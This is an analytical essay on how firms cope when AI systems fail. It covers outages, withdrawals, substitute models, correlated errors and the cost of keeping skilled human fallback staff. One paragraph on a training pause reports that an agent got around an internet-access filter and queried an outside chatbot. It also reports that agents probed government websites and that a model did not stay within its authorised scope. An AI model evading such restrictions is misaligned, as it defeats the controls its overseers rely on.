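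Customer service has fewer measurements, but in February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month. This was two-thirds of its customer service chats, and Klarna said it was equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. If its human agents were already busy with the remaining third, losing the assistant would have tripled their work.

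Klarna's estimate that its assistant does the work of 700 agents is hard to check. It implies nearly 3,300 conversations per agent per month. Klarna also said that customers used to need 11 minutes to resolve a query. At that length, 3,300 conversations take about 600 hours, but a full-time agent works perhaps 160 hours a month. The figures are consistent if agents handled about four chats at a time, or if the 11 minutes included waiting. Otherwise, Klarna would need many more than 700 people to replace the assistant.

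| Work | With the machine | By hand | Share to shed |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK flight plans, 2023 | 800 an hour | 60 an hour | 92.5% |
| Changes per developer at the company He and colleagues studied | 44.3 a month | 21.2 a month | 52% |
| Klarna's customer chats, 2024 | 3.45 million a month | 1.15 million a month, if agents were fully occupied | 67% |
| Rewriting Bun, by Sumner's estimate | 11 days | One year | 97% |

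The old flight-planning software is near the top of this range, and a company that had used AI for coding about as much as it could is at the bottom. Premise 4 is therefore true of some AI work but only partly true of the programming that most developers do with AI. The gap is widest where many copies of an AI run at once with little human involvement.

### Dropping the surplus

A company that loses 52 per cent of its code changes may lose a smaller share of what its customers want. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use. Commits, the small steps in which programmers save their work, rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete a line of code, by 140 per cent once interactive agents were added, and by 180 per cent with agents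 that work on their own. But the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent, and releases, the versions that developers publish, by 30 per cent.

How far output would fall without AI depends on what one counts. If developers lost their AI tools and went back to their earlier output, they would make 64 per cent fewer commits (1 − 100/280) but only 23 per cent fewer releases (1 − 100/130). In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage, so losing the extra apps might matter little to users.

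Bun also supports the objection. The Zig version still worked throughout the rewrite, so if Sumner had lost the model on the fifth day, he could have thrown the new code away and gone back to his earlier plan of fixing the program's memory errors gradually. He says that a year's work with no benefit to users was never a realistic option, so without AI the team would not have done the rewrite.

That comfort lasts only until the new version replaces the old one. The team must then maintain code that it could not have written in the same time. Sumner seems to have anticipated this, since he had the model closely follow the structure of the Zig program so that people who knew the old code could navigate the new code.

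The release figures also need some care, because releases may lag behind commits and a single commit that fixes a security hole can matter more than a whole new app. At the company He and colleagues studied, bug fixes and new features grew faster than changes as a whole, which would be surprising if AI were mainly adding trivial chores. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old mistakes or new ones made by AI, and their data do not show how much the added code was worth.

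Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference between commits and releases to human bottlenecks, the steps that people still have to do and that hold up the rest. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, and at a high value a firm could swap them freely. A value of 0.25 explains why a large increase in AI code produces few extra releases, but it also means that extra human effort is a poor replacement for missing AI during an outage. The estimate can't hold when there is no AI at all, since developers released software before they had any.

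Even when most of the work is dispensable, someone has to identify the work that must be done. The insurer with 1,000 claims a day, for example, might have 20 handlers who each work eight hours and spend 48 minutes on a claim, which gives it the human capacity to settle 200. The claims include one from a family with no heating and one from a shopkeeper who cannot open. Spending five minutes on each claim to judge its urgency would take 83 of the 160 hours available, so the handlers could settle only 96 claims instead of 200. If 1,920 claims arrived each day, sorting them would take all of the handlers' time.

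Without reading any claims, the insurer could settle the smallest first, or those from customers it already lists as vulnerable, but either rule would miss the shopkeeper. Shedding work also works best when somebody has agreed the rule beforehand, and NATS already had an established way to restrict flights. Where the AI had been doing the sorting, as in the radiology departments, staff fall back on order of arrival.

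Dropping work is even harder for software teams, because removing one change can break others that depend on it. A team that postpones half of its planned changes has to know which ones depend on which, and it may not know this well if AI agents wrote the plan.

### Work that can wait

Much cognitive work also tolerates delay, which is the stronger objection to premise 4. The waiting-time formula makes this precise. If customers can wait for a time D without serious harm, the longest wait T × (1 − H/L) must not exceed D. Rearranged, people have to handle at least

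H = L × (1 − D/T)

and when D is longer than the outage, they need not handle anything. This is a version for queues of the nuclear regulator's comparison between time required and time available.

For the insurer with 1,000 claims a day, arriving evenly around the clock, the formula gives these minimum rates by hand:

| Longest wait customers can accept | Outage of 3 hours | Outage of 3 days | Withdrawal for 19 days |
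|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 667 a day | 986 a day | 998 a day |
| Two days | None | 333 a day | 895 a day |
| One week | None | None | 632 a day |

The overlapping outages in early September 2026 lasted about three hours, and customers were without Fable 5 for nineteen days. With human capacity for 200 claims a day, the insurer can get through a three-hour outage if its customers will wait two days, and a three-day outage if they will wait a week. It cannot get through a nineteen-day withdrawal even if they will wait a week. Whether the insurer can get through a short outage therefore depends on how long customers will wait, and hardly at all on the ratio between machine and human speed.

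The objection therefore holds in many cases. Most AI outages so far have been short, and much office work can wait a day. A department with such work has a natural degraded mode, which is to pause during the outage and catch up afterwards, provided the restored system has spare capacity.

However, D falls when a company promises faster answers. Klarna's resolution time fell from 11 minutes to under two. Nobody at the company had to decide to give up a safety margin, because faster service looks like a plain improvement. In the table, moving from the bottom row to the top means the insurer can no longer ignore a three-hour outage and must process 667 claims a day by hand.

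People also change what they send. When customers can get an answer at any hour, they may ask more often, and an insurer that can read any document may request more. L then grows with the AI's capacity, while H stays the same or shrinks.

When systems are linked, a lack of spare capacity in one can slow recovery from a failure in another. At Swanwick the restored software processed the next four hours of flight plans in about nine minutes, so NATS's own backlog was trivial. But airlines cancelled more flights the next day, and according to NATS, passengers were still waiting for replacement flights for the rest of the week. That queue cleared only as fast as seats were available in a busy holiday season. If a cancelled flight had 180 seats and 162 passengers, and later flights on the route are equally full, each has 18 free seats, so the airline needs nine later flights to carry those passengers.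 In the formula, A − L is small, and improving the flight-planning software would not increase it.

An AI system that approves loans, orders parts or checks payments can have the same effect on whoever acts next. If a builder's crew can't start repairing a flooded kitchen until the insurer approves the work, three days without approvals may make the builder lose his slot for the month, and the family will still be waiting after the insurer has cleared its queue.

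## Another model or a simpler program as the fallback

People are too slow to take over much of the work that AI now does, but another machine might keep up. If a firm's main model fails, the firm could switch to a second supplier's model, an older or smaller model, a model on its own computers, or a program that applies fixed rules. This is the strongest reply to the argument because it avoids both premises 3 and 4. A substitute model doesn't need a procedure that people can follow, and it works at machine speed.

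The argument doesn't rule out using another model or a simpler program as the fallback, since it covers only fallbacks that nobody had to build. A few machine fallbacks are nearly natural. When Gene Kim lost Fable 5, his sessions switched to Opus 4.8 without any preparation on his part, because Anthropic was still running the older model. But Opus could not do the work until he found the notes that Fable had drafted.

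### What each model can cover

A firm that wants to change suppliers quickly can send all its applications' requests through a layer of its own software, which forwards them to whichever supplier the firm has chosen. Shelby recommends such a layer and advises firms to avoid single-supplier features wherever they need to be able to switch. Even when nothing is wrong, the firm gives up useful features and has to keep testing a model it rarely uses.

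A second supplier can work well. When ChatGPT failed for thousands of people in April 2026, Claude and Gemini had small rises in traffic and mostly stayed up, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Outage Hits Thousands of Users Worldwide, OpenAI Investigates*.

A firm can also rent the same model from another host and keep its prompts unchanged. In August and September 2025, a routing fault at Anthropic sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. At its peak the fault affected 16% of requests, but only 0.18% of those made through Amazon's cloud service and less than 0.0004% of those made through Google's, according to *a postmortem of three recent issues*, a copy of Anthropic's own account. Changing hosts doesn't help if the developer withdraws the model.

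An older or smaller model from the same supplier is the easiest substitute to adopt because the firm already has the account and the connection. It will handle standard cases but fail at more of the difficult ones, so the firm may have to hold those back. It also tends to run on the same infrastructure as the main model. Free Press Journal's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* reports that errors affected Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5, Opus 5 and the older Opus 4.8 together for about three hours and 24 minutes on 24 August 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's programming interface, ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex all had raised error rates on the same Saturday, in the company's fourth incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). A firm that had planned to fall back on a cheaper OpenAI model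 that day would probably have had trouble with it too.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. Once a firm has a copy, no supplier can switch it off or alter it. But the firm needs the hardware to run it. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it needs one of the largest AI chips or several smaller ones working together.

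Suppose the insurer that receives 1,000 claims a day needs a model to write 5,000 fragments of text for each claim. That is five million a day, or about 58 a second, which one well-equipped server can normally produce. A software company running dozens of agents would need far more machines, and they would sit idle until the main model failed. The best open-weight models have also generally trailed the best closed ones, so a firm that falls back on one should expect weaker work on hard cases.

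### How card networks stand in for a bank

Fixed rules give up the most ability, but they have the longest record as a machine fallback. The best example comes from card payments.

When a shopper pays by card, the shop's bank sends a request through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, often with machine learning, and approves or declines the payment within seconds. If its system doesn't answer, the network decides on the bank's behalf, which the industry calls stand-in processing. The network applies limits that it and the issuing bank set beforehand, such as a maximum amount per payment and a maximum number of payments per card, and refuses cards listed as lost or stolen. When the issuing bank's system is working again, the network sends it a record of the decisions, and the bank updates its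 accounts.

The network normally can't check the customer's balance, so some approvals will be mistakes. Suppose 10,000 payments arrive while a bank is down and the limit is £100. The network approves the 8,500 payments under the limit, which average £25. If 1% of those customers don't have the money, 85 approvals worth £2,125 are mistakes, and the other 8,415 customers buy what they can afford. The remaining 1,500 payments fail, though the bank would have approved most of them. A higher limit would let more of these through at greater risk, and the bank has to set the limit before the outage.

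Stand-in processing works because the answer is yes or no, the limit caps the loss on each payment, and the bank can correct the account later. An insurer could do the same for small claims by paying anything under £500 on an established policy, the sort of rule that older claims software used. AI can write such rules in advance as code that runs without it. But a spending limit is no use for answering a complaint letter or interpreting a contract clause.

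The substitute also has to detect that the main system has failed. In June 2018 Visa's own European network broke down for hours because a switch in one data centre failed only partly, which stopped the backup switch from taking over. In 2020 Visa announced a more capable stand-in, in which a deep-learning model imitates the bank's past decisions. This version should approve more good payments than flat limits do, but it also has more in common with the system it replaces.

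### Three suppliers down on one morning

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (which many reports still call xAI) all had outages in the same few hours. The times below are Pacific Time.

| Company | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude) | About 6:25 am | 9:16 am | An infrastructure issue |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | 6:30 am | About 10:05 am | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
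| OpenAI (ChatGPT and Codex) | 7:43 am | 8:17 am for the first fault, 9:55 am for later errors | A routing error |

The stated causes come from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI didn't disclose what had gone wrong in Memphis, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* puts OpenAI's recovery at 9:15, but Engadget and a copy of OpenAI's status entry in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) put it at 9:55. The routing error itself lasted 34 minutes. OpenAI said only that it had resolved the later errors with mitigation measures.

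The three companies' troubles therefore began within 80 minutes of one another, and all three had some trouble for about an hour and a half. SpaceXAI reported an outage, but Anthropic and OpenAI reported higher error rates, so some customers could still reach Claude and ChatGPT. Even so, International Business Times reported that Downdetector received more than 340,000 reports about ChatGPT, its largest count for the service in over a year.

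Cursor, a coding tool that runs on models from several companies, still reported an outage of its own and blamed Grok and Claude, according to 9to5Google. Using several models protects a product only if each can do the others' jobs. If one model plans a change and another writes the code, the product depends on both and will fail more often than it would with one.

#### Whether the failures had a link

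No common cause has emerged. ITPro found that Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud services had reported no downtime, and the network company Cloudflare told it that services were running normally. The most likely link is between SpaceXAI and Anthropic, which agreed in May 2026 to rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, one of the Memphis data centres. SpaceXAI's apology for the September outage included its "impacted compute partners" without naming them, and Anthropic hadn't said whether its own trouble was connected.

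Claude and Grok failed within minutes of each other, which shared capacity would explain. But if Anthropic has all of Colossus 1, Grok presumably runs on other machines, so a single fault would have had to affect both systems, perhaps through power or networking. Anthropic also uses computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing the Memphis site would not have to take Claude down entirely. This is consistent with the errors affecting some Claude models more than others.

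OpenAI has no known link to Memphis. Some users on X suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is consistent with this, since OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour after the others'. The same thing may have happened in June 2024, when ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity were down together. Perplexity attributed its trouble to a surge in requests, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024), and ChatGPT had already failed once overnight.

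A surge can overload a service that has little spare capacity. Suppose supplier A handles 100 units of work an hour, and supplier B handles 30 and can handle at most 36. If A fails, B can absorb 6% of A's work. If 10% moves over, B receives 40 units, and its regular customers start to see errors. Software that automatically repeats failed requests adds to the overload. If every failure triggers two more attempts, a service that is failing completely receives three times its normal traffic. OpenAI described a similar problem after an earlier outage, in which a login system had too little spare capacity and repeated requests made the overload worse.

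There are good reasons to doubt the suggestion, though. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which can happen without extra users. In another incident, OpenAI found that one of its own configuration changes had sent far too much traffic to a small part of its capacity, and the service failed for about 40 minutes. ChatGPT also has about 900 million weekly users, so users switching from two smaller services would probably add little to its load. Extra traffic might have turned a survivable routing error into an outage, but nobody has published evidence that it did.

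Coincidence is also more plausible than it seems. Suppose, using invented rates, that each supplier has one three-hour outage every ten days, at random. Another supplier's outage overlaps a given one if it starts within the three hours before or after, a window of six hours out of 240, or one chance in 40. If all three suppliers fail independently, the chance that both of the others overlap is one in 1,600. But if Claude and Grok failed from one cause, only OpenAI's timing needs explaining, and with dozens of outages a year, a one in 40 overlap like that morning's isn't surprising.

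CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* raises the possibility that an unseen shared dependency, rather than chance, caused the overlap. In either case, a firm that had planned to switch suppliers may have found its substitute down too, but the cause matters for predicting how often outages will overlap again.

### How much a common cause costs

Two AI suppliers that share a weak point can suffer a common-cause failure, as the airliner's iced-up probes and Swanwick's identical backup software did. Reliability engineers estimate its effect with a simple formula. Let q be the fraction of time that each of two suppliers is down, and let β be the share of that downtime that comes from causes they have in common. Then the fraction of time that both are down is approximately

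βq + ((1 − β)q)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers separate failures that happen to overlap. Suppose each supplier is down 1% of the time, close to what Anthropic reported for early 2026. A firm with one supplier is then without AI for about 88 hours a year. With two suppliers and no shared causes (β = 0), both are down at once for only 53 minutes a year. If 5% of the downtime has a shared cause, both are down for 5.2 hours, 4.4 of them because of shared causes.

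A second supplier is a large improvement, since five hours is far better than 88. Adding a third or fourth brings little more if they all share the same weak point. A substitute that depends on different things is more useful, but firms often can't tell which one does. On 23 July 2026 OpenAI had errors between 7:44 am and 2:26 pm because of failed network maintenance at a company that supplies its infrastructure. After an initial recovery, that company's automatic defences against hostile traffic caused a second wave of disruption (OpenAI, 2026). If a rival AI company had relied on the same infrastructure in that region, its customers might have lost service too, and their contracts might not have warned them of the risk.

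### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can run in different countries on different hardware and still fail together because they get the same cases wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and three colleagues looked for such shared errors in more than 350 models, using results from two public leaderboards of test questions and a task in which models screened résumés. They measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, compared with about 33% for two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question.

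Models from the same company or with the same design resembled each other more. But the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even across companies. Another 2025 paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. This is a problem for firms because the substitutes they most want are the best models from other suppliers.

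These tests may overstate the overlap. Some questions have a wrong answer in the marking key, so two good models that both answer correctly would count as making the same mistake. The questions also had a fixed set of answers, whereas two models drafting a contract can go wrong in many different ways. The studies predate the newest models.

Suppose two models each get 10% of cases wrong, and each case has four possible answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1% of cases and would give the same wrong answer in about 0.33%. If instead the second model is wrong in half of the cases where the first is wrong, and their wrong answers then match 60% of the time, they give the same wrong answer in 3% of cases. A firm that looked for errors by comparing the two models would then miss about three in ten of the first model's mistakes, instead of one in thirty.

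When the main model is unavailable, a fallback model that makes the same mistakes leaves the firm no worse off than before. The shared mistakes matter when they are the reason the firm is replacing the main model. For example, a lender that discovers its credit model misjudges self-employed applicants might switch to another supplier's model, get much the same misjudgments, and trust them more.

### Why switching models takes work

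An interface layer can send a request to another supplier in a fraction of a second, but the new model may respond differently. Firms add instructions to a prompt to correct a model's mistakes until the results are acceptable, so the final prompt is partly a list of corrections for that model. *PromptBridge*, a 2025 paper on moving prompts between models, found that a prompt tuned for one model often performs substantially worse on a second model than a prompt tuned for the second.

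Tools cause similar trouble. An agent that files claims has to send each instruction to the claims database in an exact format, and small differences in reliability add up over a long job. If a task takes 20 steps and the main model gets each step right 99.5% of the time, it completes about 90% of tasks without an error. A substitute that gets each step right 98% of the time would look almost as good in a short test but would complete only about 67% without an error.

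The checks around a model also depend on it. Suppose an insurer's fraud model scores each claim from 0 to 1, and staff investigate the 20 of each day's 1,000 claims that score above 0.8. A replacement may rank claims equally well but give generally higher scores, so that 60 claims score above 0.8. Staff then have three times as many claims to investigate until someone finds a new cut-off, which requires past claims with known outcomes.

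A firm can prepare a substitute model ahead of time by keeping a separate prompt, cut-off and set of test cases for it, but it has to repeat the tests whenever either model changes. Without that upkeep, the firm has an account with another supplier but doesn't know whether the model can do the work. Even a well-tested substitute may struggle to finish a job another agent started, because it needs a record of what that agent did and promised.

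Where small delays are acceptable, it may be better to wait for the original model than to switch. If retuning for a substitute takes a day and a typical outage lasts three hours, the original will usually be back before the substitute is ready. Switching to an untested substitute is worthwhile mainly when the original will be unavailable for a long time.

### Models withdrawn or halted on purpose

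Fable 5 was suspended in June 2026 under a US government national security order that kept it from customers for nineteen days. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so an older model from the same supplier was a good substitute, though it is a poor one in many outages. Many customers presumably switched to one, as Gene Kim did.

The next order might be broader. If a German insurer has accounts at both Anthropic and OpenAI, one government could order both companies to stop serving it, and the insurer would lose both at once even if their data centres were entirely separate. A supplier in another country would avoid this, and so would an open-weight model the insurer had already downloaded. A government could still make it illegal to use the copy, but it could not switch it off from abroad.

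OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was its own decision. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got around a filter on its internet access on 20 September and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

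News reports treated this as a pause in training, which would have left customers with their existing models. The clearest effect on customers was a delay. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Firms couldn't yet have built anything on that model, so they had nothing to replace.

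A similar halt to a model already in service would be harder on firms that use agents than on firms that use a chatbot. Without tools, a model can still summarise a claim, but it can't open the file or send the payment. The reason for a halt could also apply to the substitutes. If one company stops its agents because they evade restrictions, a careful customer would want to know whether other companies' agents do the same before giving them the work.

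### Which substitute covers which loss

The table assumes that the firm has tested the substitute on the firm's own work. If a model fails unnoticed, no substitute takes over until something reveals the failure, so the last row shows how well each substitute could help reveal it.

| How the firm loses its AI | Second supplier | Older or smaller model from the same supplier | Open-weight model on the firm's machines | Fixed rules |
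|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Usually covers it, unless both suppliers fail together | Often fails in the same outage | Covers it if the hardware can carry the load | Cover simple cases |
| Withdrawal | Covers it, unless one order reaches both suppliers | Covers it if the order spares that model | Covers it, unless the law forbids using the copy | Cover simple cases while the rules stay current |
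| Loss of trust | Covers it, unless the models share the fault | Covers it only if the fault is new to the main model | Covers it, unless the models share the fault or an intruder is in the firm's own systems | Cover simple cases, and staff can inspect every rule |
| Unnoticed failure | Disagreement between the models can reveal errors, but not shared ones | Likely to miss more errors, since models from one company resemble each other | An unchanging copy can help show that the supplier has altered the main model | Catch only answers outside set limits |

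## What it costs to keep people able to take over

Every substitute in that comparison is a machine, and two machines can share an outage, a government order or a blind spot. A data centre outage rarely puts people out of action too. A firm could therefore keep staff who are able to take over as a designed fallback, but maintaining that ability is difficult.

According to Shelby, human oversight counts as protection only if the firm has enough staff who can still do the work without the AI and who practise taking over often enough to keep that ability. If the firm has closed the manual process or let it decline, Shelby calls the fallback fictional and the AI system irreducible, even if the firm's records show otherwise. One of the paper's examples is a financial firm whose AI assistant answers customers' first questions. The assistant has a real fallback for now, because the firm's contact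 centre keeps enough people to handle all of them. Shelby worries less that the assistant will fail than that the firm will be tempted to shrink the contact centre until it can no longer handle all the questions.

That temptation is easy to price. Take the insurer with 1,000 claims a day and 20 handlers who can settle 200 of them. Once the AI can settle everything, the handlers' salaries pay for work that it would have done anyway. At an invented £50,000 each, the reserve costs £1 million a year. Suppose a three-day outage costs the insurer £300,000 in compensation and lost customers if it has no handlers, and £100,000 if it has them. The reserve is worth its cost when

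C < n × (X₀ − X₁)

where C is its yearly cost, n the number of outages a year, and X₀ and X₁ the loss per outage without and with it. Here the handlers save £200,000 per outage, so the insurer would need more than five such outages a year to justify them. A manager who expects one every two years saves money by letting them go, and doesn't have to be careless to do it.

### Why a better AI can leave weaker staff

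The sum above treats the handlers' skill as fixed. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, let the organisation choose how much skill to maintain, and find that improving the AI can lower the amount it chooses. They model people who check work rather than produce it. In their scenario, staff review changes to an important software service with help from an automated checker, and then the checker stops working.

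They measure checking ability with a standard index from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound items wrongly flagged)

The function z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A team that catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound items has a d′ of 1.645. Squaring the index is useful because the squares of independent sources of evidence add up. In the illustration,

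d′² = 0.25 + K + G

The 0.25 is what people manage without special training, K is the skill that training and practice add, and G is what the checker adds, which is zero when the checker is down.

Take a team with K = 2.46 and give it one more unit of skill. The formula gives these results, with wrongly flagged items held at 5%:

- With no checker, the team catches 61% of errors instead of 50%.
- With the weakest checker in the illustration (G = 2.25), it catches 79% instead of 72%.
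- With the strongest (G = 16), it catches 99.7% instead of 99.6%.

The extra skill costs the same in each case. With the strong checker running, it buys almost nothing.

In the model, staff skill fades by 15% a period unless the organisation replaces it. The organisation can set aside routine work for staff to practise on, or pay for training, and it picks the mix that minimises the total of these costs and the harm from missed errors. It knows that skills fade and that the checker is down a fifth of the time, in outages averaging about eight periods. The table shows where three such organisations end up after the checker has worked for a long time.

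| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill (K) | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

These results come from a simulation whose settings Gan and Gan chose for illustration, not from observing any organisation. Gan and Gan do prove the direction of the effect when skill and the checker can substitute for each other. Some tools instead make experts more valuable, for instance by finding evidence that only an expert can interpret, and an organisation using such a tool might have reason to keep more skill.

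The organisation with the strongest checker recovers most of the lost ground within ten periods, partly because the model assumes that new training takes effect after one period. Real training can take much longer, and retraining that starts after a failure can't improve the decisions staff make before it takes effect. Suppose training takes four months to help and skill fades by 10% a month. To stay good enough throughout, the team must start with 1/0.9³ = 1.37 times the skill it needs, which falls to 1.23, 1.11 and 1.00 over the next three months.

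None of these organisations is shirking, because each bears all the harm its missed errors cause, but most real firms don't bear all of theirs. If the organisation with the middle checker bears only 30% of the harm, it keeps a skill of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and when the checker first fails it catches 23% of errors instead of 50%.

Staff can also leave. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm that gives people work even though this lowers current output, because the work builds the skill the firm will need if the AI fails. A more reliable AI makes that need less likely. If workers can change jobs, the firm can't keep all the skill it builds. But the chance to learn also helps it recruit, so mobility doesn't always discourage the firm from giving people this work.

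### How much practice keeps a skill

The clearest evidence that skill fades with AI comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced software that helps to spot growths. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 procedures, yet the share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, and Gan and Gan point out that the drop could reflect changes in effort or in the patients rather than lost skill. Other researchers have also disputed the causal interpretation, and the journal article now carries a correction. In a test of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent flying predicted how well they flew a precision approach by hand better than total experience did.

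If practice is what preserves skill, a firm needs to know how much. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, gives a formula for the smallest share of cases that people must work through themselves to keep their skill from falling:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

In an equation by Singh and colleagues, people gain skill at a rate of φπh from the cases they work themselves and lose it at a rate of γ(1 − h) through the cases where they only approve the AI's answer. Here h is the share of cases people work themselves, π is the share the AI gets wrong, φ is how fast people learn, and γ is how fast skill fades. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives h = γ/(γ + φπ).

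For software development, Bauer uses φ = 0.60, an AI failure rate of π = 0.30, and γ = 0.55. Then φπ = 0.18 and h = 0.55 / 0.73, so developers would have to work about 75% of cases themselves. Across five occupations, this share ranges from 75% for auditing and software to 92% for radiology, where the AI fails in only 10% of cases. The formula also implies that people need more practice as the AI improves. If the AI's failure rate in software fell from 30% to 5%, developers would have to work 95% of cases themselves, leaving little reason to buy it.

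This result assumes, oddly, that people learn only from the cases the AI gets wrong. A radiologist who reads a scan unaided presumably gets some practice from it even if the software would have read it correctly. When Bauer assumes instead that checking a correct answer teaches half as much as a failure, the figure for radiology drops from 92% to 67%. He suspects that checking teaches much less than that, because in an experiment with mammograms the share that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But those readers saw the AI's suggestion, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much someone learns by working without one. If every case taught as much as a failure, the formula would give 48% for software and 53% for radiology.

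*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) concludes that requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI, about one day a week, preserves most of their capability, but its simulation results don't support this. Capability in the simulation runs from 0 to 1 and starts near 0.8. It ends at 0.159 without any requirement and at 0.305 with the 20% rule. The result with the rule is 92% higher, but it is under 40% of the starting level and below the paper's threshold for resilience, 0.5. Of the rules tested, only one, which required 40%, ended above that threshold, at 0.528.

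Two assumptions separate this 20% from Bauer's 75% to 92%. In the simulation, people learn from any task they do themselves, whether or not the AI would have failed at it. Park and colleagues also measure success against a population that has lost nearly everything, while Bauer asks for no decline at all. Their equation for capability H shows how much the choice of target matters:

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

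D is the share of tasks that people hand to the AI, α is the learning rate and β the forgetting rate. The factor (1 − H) means that experts gain little from each extra case, while they have the most to forget. Capability holds steady when the two terms are equal, so the share of work that people must keep is

1 − D = βH / (α(H + 0.01)(1 − H) + βH)

With H = 0.8, the paper's baseline learning rate of 0.05, and the forgetting rates it tests (0.01 to 0.10), people must do between 50% and 91% of the work themselves. This is roughly the same as Bauer's answer to the same question. The 20% in the simulation is also in addition to other practice, because the simulation assumes that AI can do only about 70% of tasks.

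The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Bauer describes his parameters as orders of magnitude and both papers rely on the disputed colonoscopy study. Park and colleagues use it to set the forgetting rate for medicine, and Bauer uses it to justify a high rate for radiology. Existing rules require much less practice. American reactor operators keep an active licence by working seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts a quarter, roughly a ninth of full-time hours, and taking a yearly operating test. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type every 90 days. Nobody has shown that these minimums are enough to prepare people for an emergency. In 2016 a government auditor found that the American aviation regulator, which had been encouraging pilots to fly by hand, was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

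Fallback staff only need to be good enough at the urgent work, though, which is closer to the minimum standard that Gan and Gan consider than to keeping all their old skill. Only the people in the reserve need the practice, too. If each of the insurer's 20 handlers deals with ten claims a day and works 75% of them unaided, they settle 150 claims by hand, or 15% of the firm's total, and the AI can handle the rest. The high percentages therefore don't rule out a human fallback, but they do mean that the insurer can't get one cheaply by giving a few supervisors an annual exercise.

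### Why firms keep running a system they could stop

The price looks bearable for this insurer, since £1 million spread over 365,000 claims a year comes to less than £3 each. Competition is the usual explanation for why firms won't pay, but customers also can't see what they would be paying for. As Bauer observes, a client who receives excellent AI-assisted work can't tell from it whether the professional could have caught the AI's mistake, so a firm with a strong reserve looks the same as a firm with none until the system fails.

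Bauer's paper is mainly about whether a firm could prove its ability by accepting liability for failures. A firm with skilled staff would expect to pay out less often, so it could afford to accept more liability. Whether this works depends on contract law. In his calibration, clients of private British software firms could tell providers apart across about half of the range of skill, but clients in the American configurations could not tell them apart at all. He presents these results as scenarios, not estimates. He also runs a compliance advisory firm, so he has some commercial interest in the subject.

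The lack of a reserve also affects decisions on days when nothing has visibly failed. Suppose the insurer's manager suspects that the claims model has developed a fault, and has full authority to switch it off for three days while engineers look. Using the earlier figures, stopping costs £100,000 with the handlers and £300,000 without them. Say that a real fault would cost £500,000 if the model kept running. Stopping is worthwhile when

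p > cost of stopping / cost of the fault

where p is the probability that the fault is real. With the handlers, the manager should stop the model once p passes 20%. Without them, the threshold is 60%, so a sensible manager would keep running a system that is more likely than not to be faulty. Nobody has taken away the off switch, but using it now costs three times as much.

This gives the reserve a value that the outage calculation left out. If such suspicions arise several times a year, being able to stop at low cost may be worth more than protection against outages. A firm that has already let its reserve go will stop less often, so it will have fewer occasions to notice that it needs one.

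Competition makes stopping even more expensive. If one insurer halts its model for a week, 800 claims a day pile up while its competitors keep paying claims within minutes, and customers who leave may not come back. If all insurers stopped together, none would lose customers to the others, but no single firm can arrange that.

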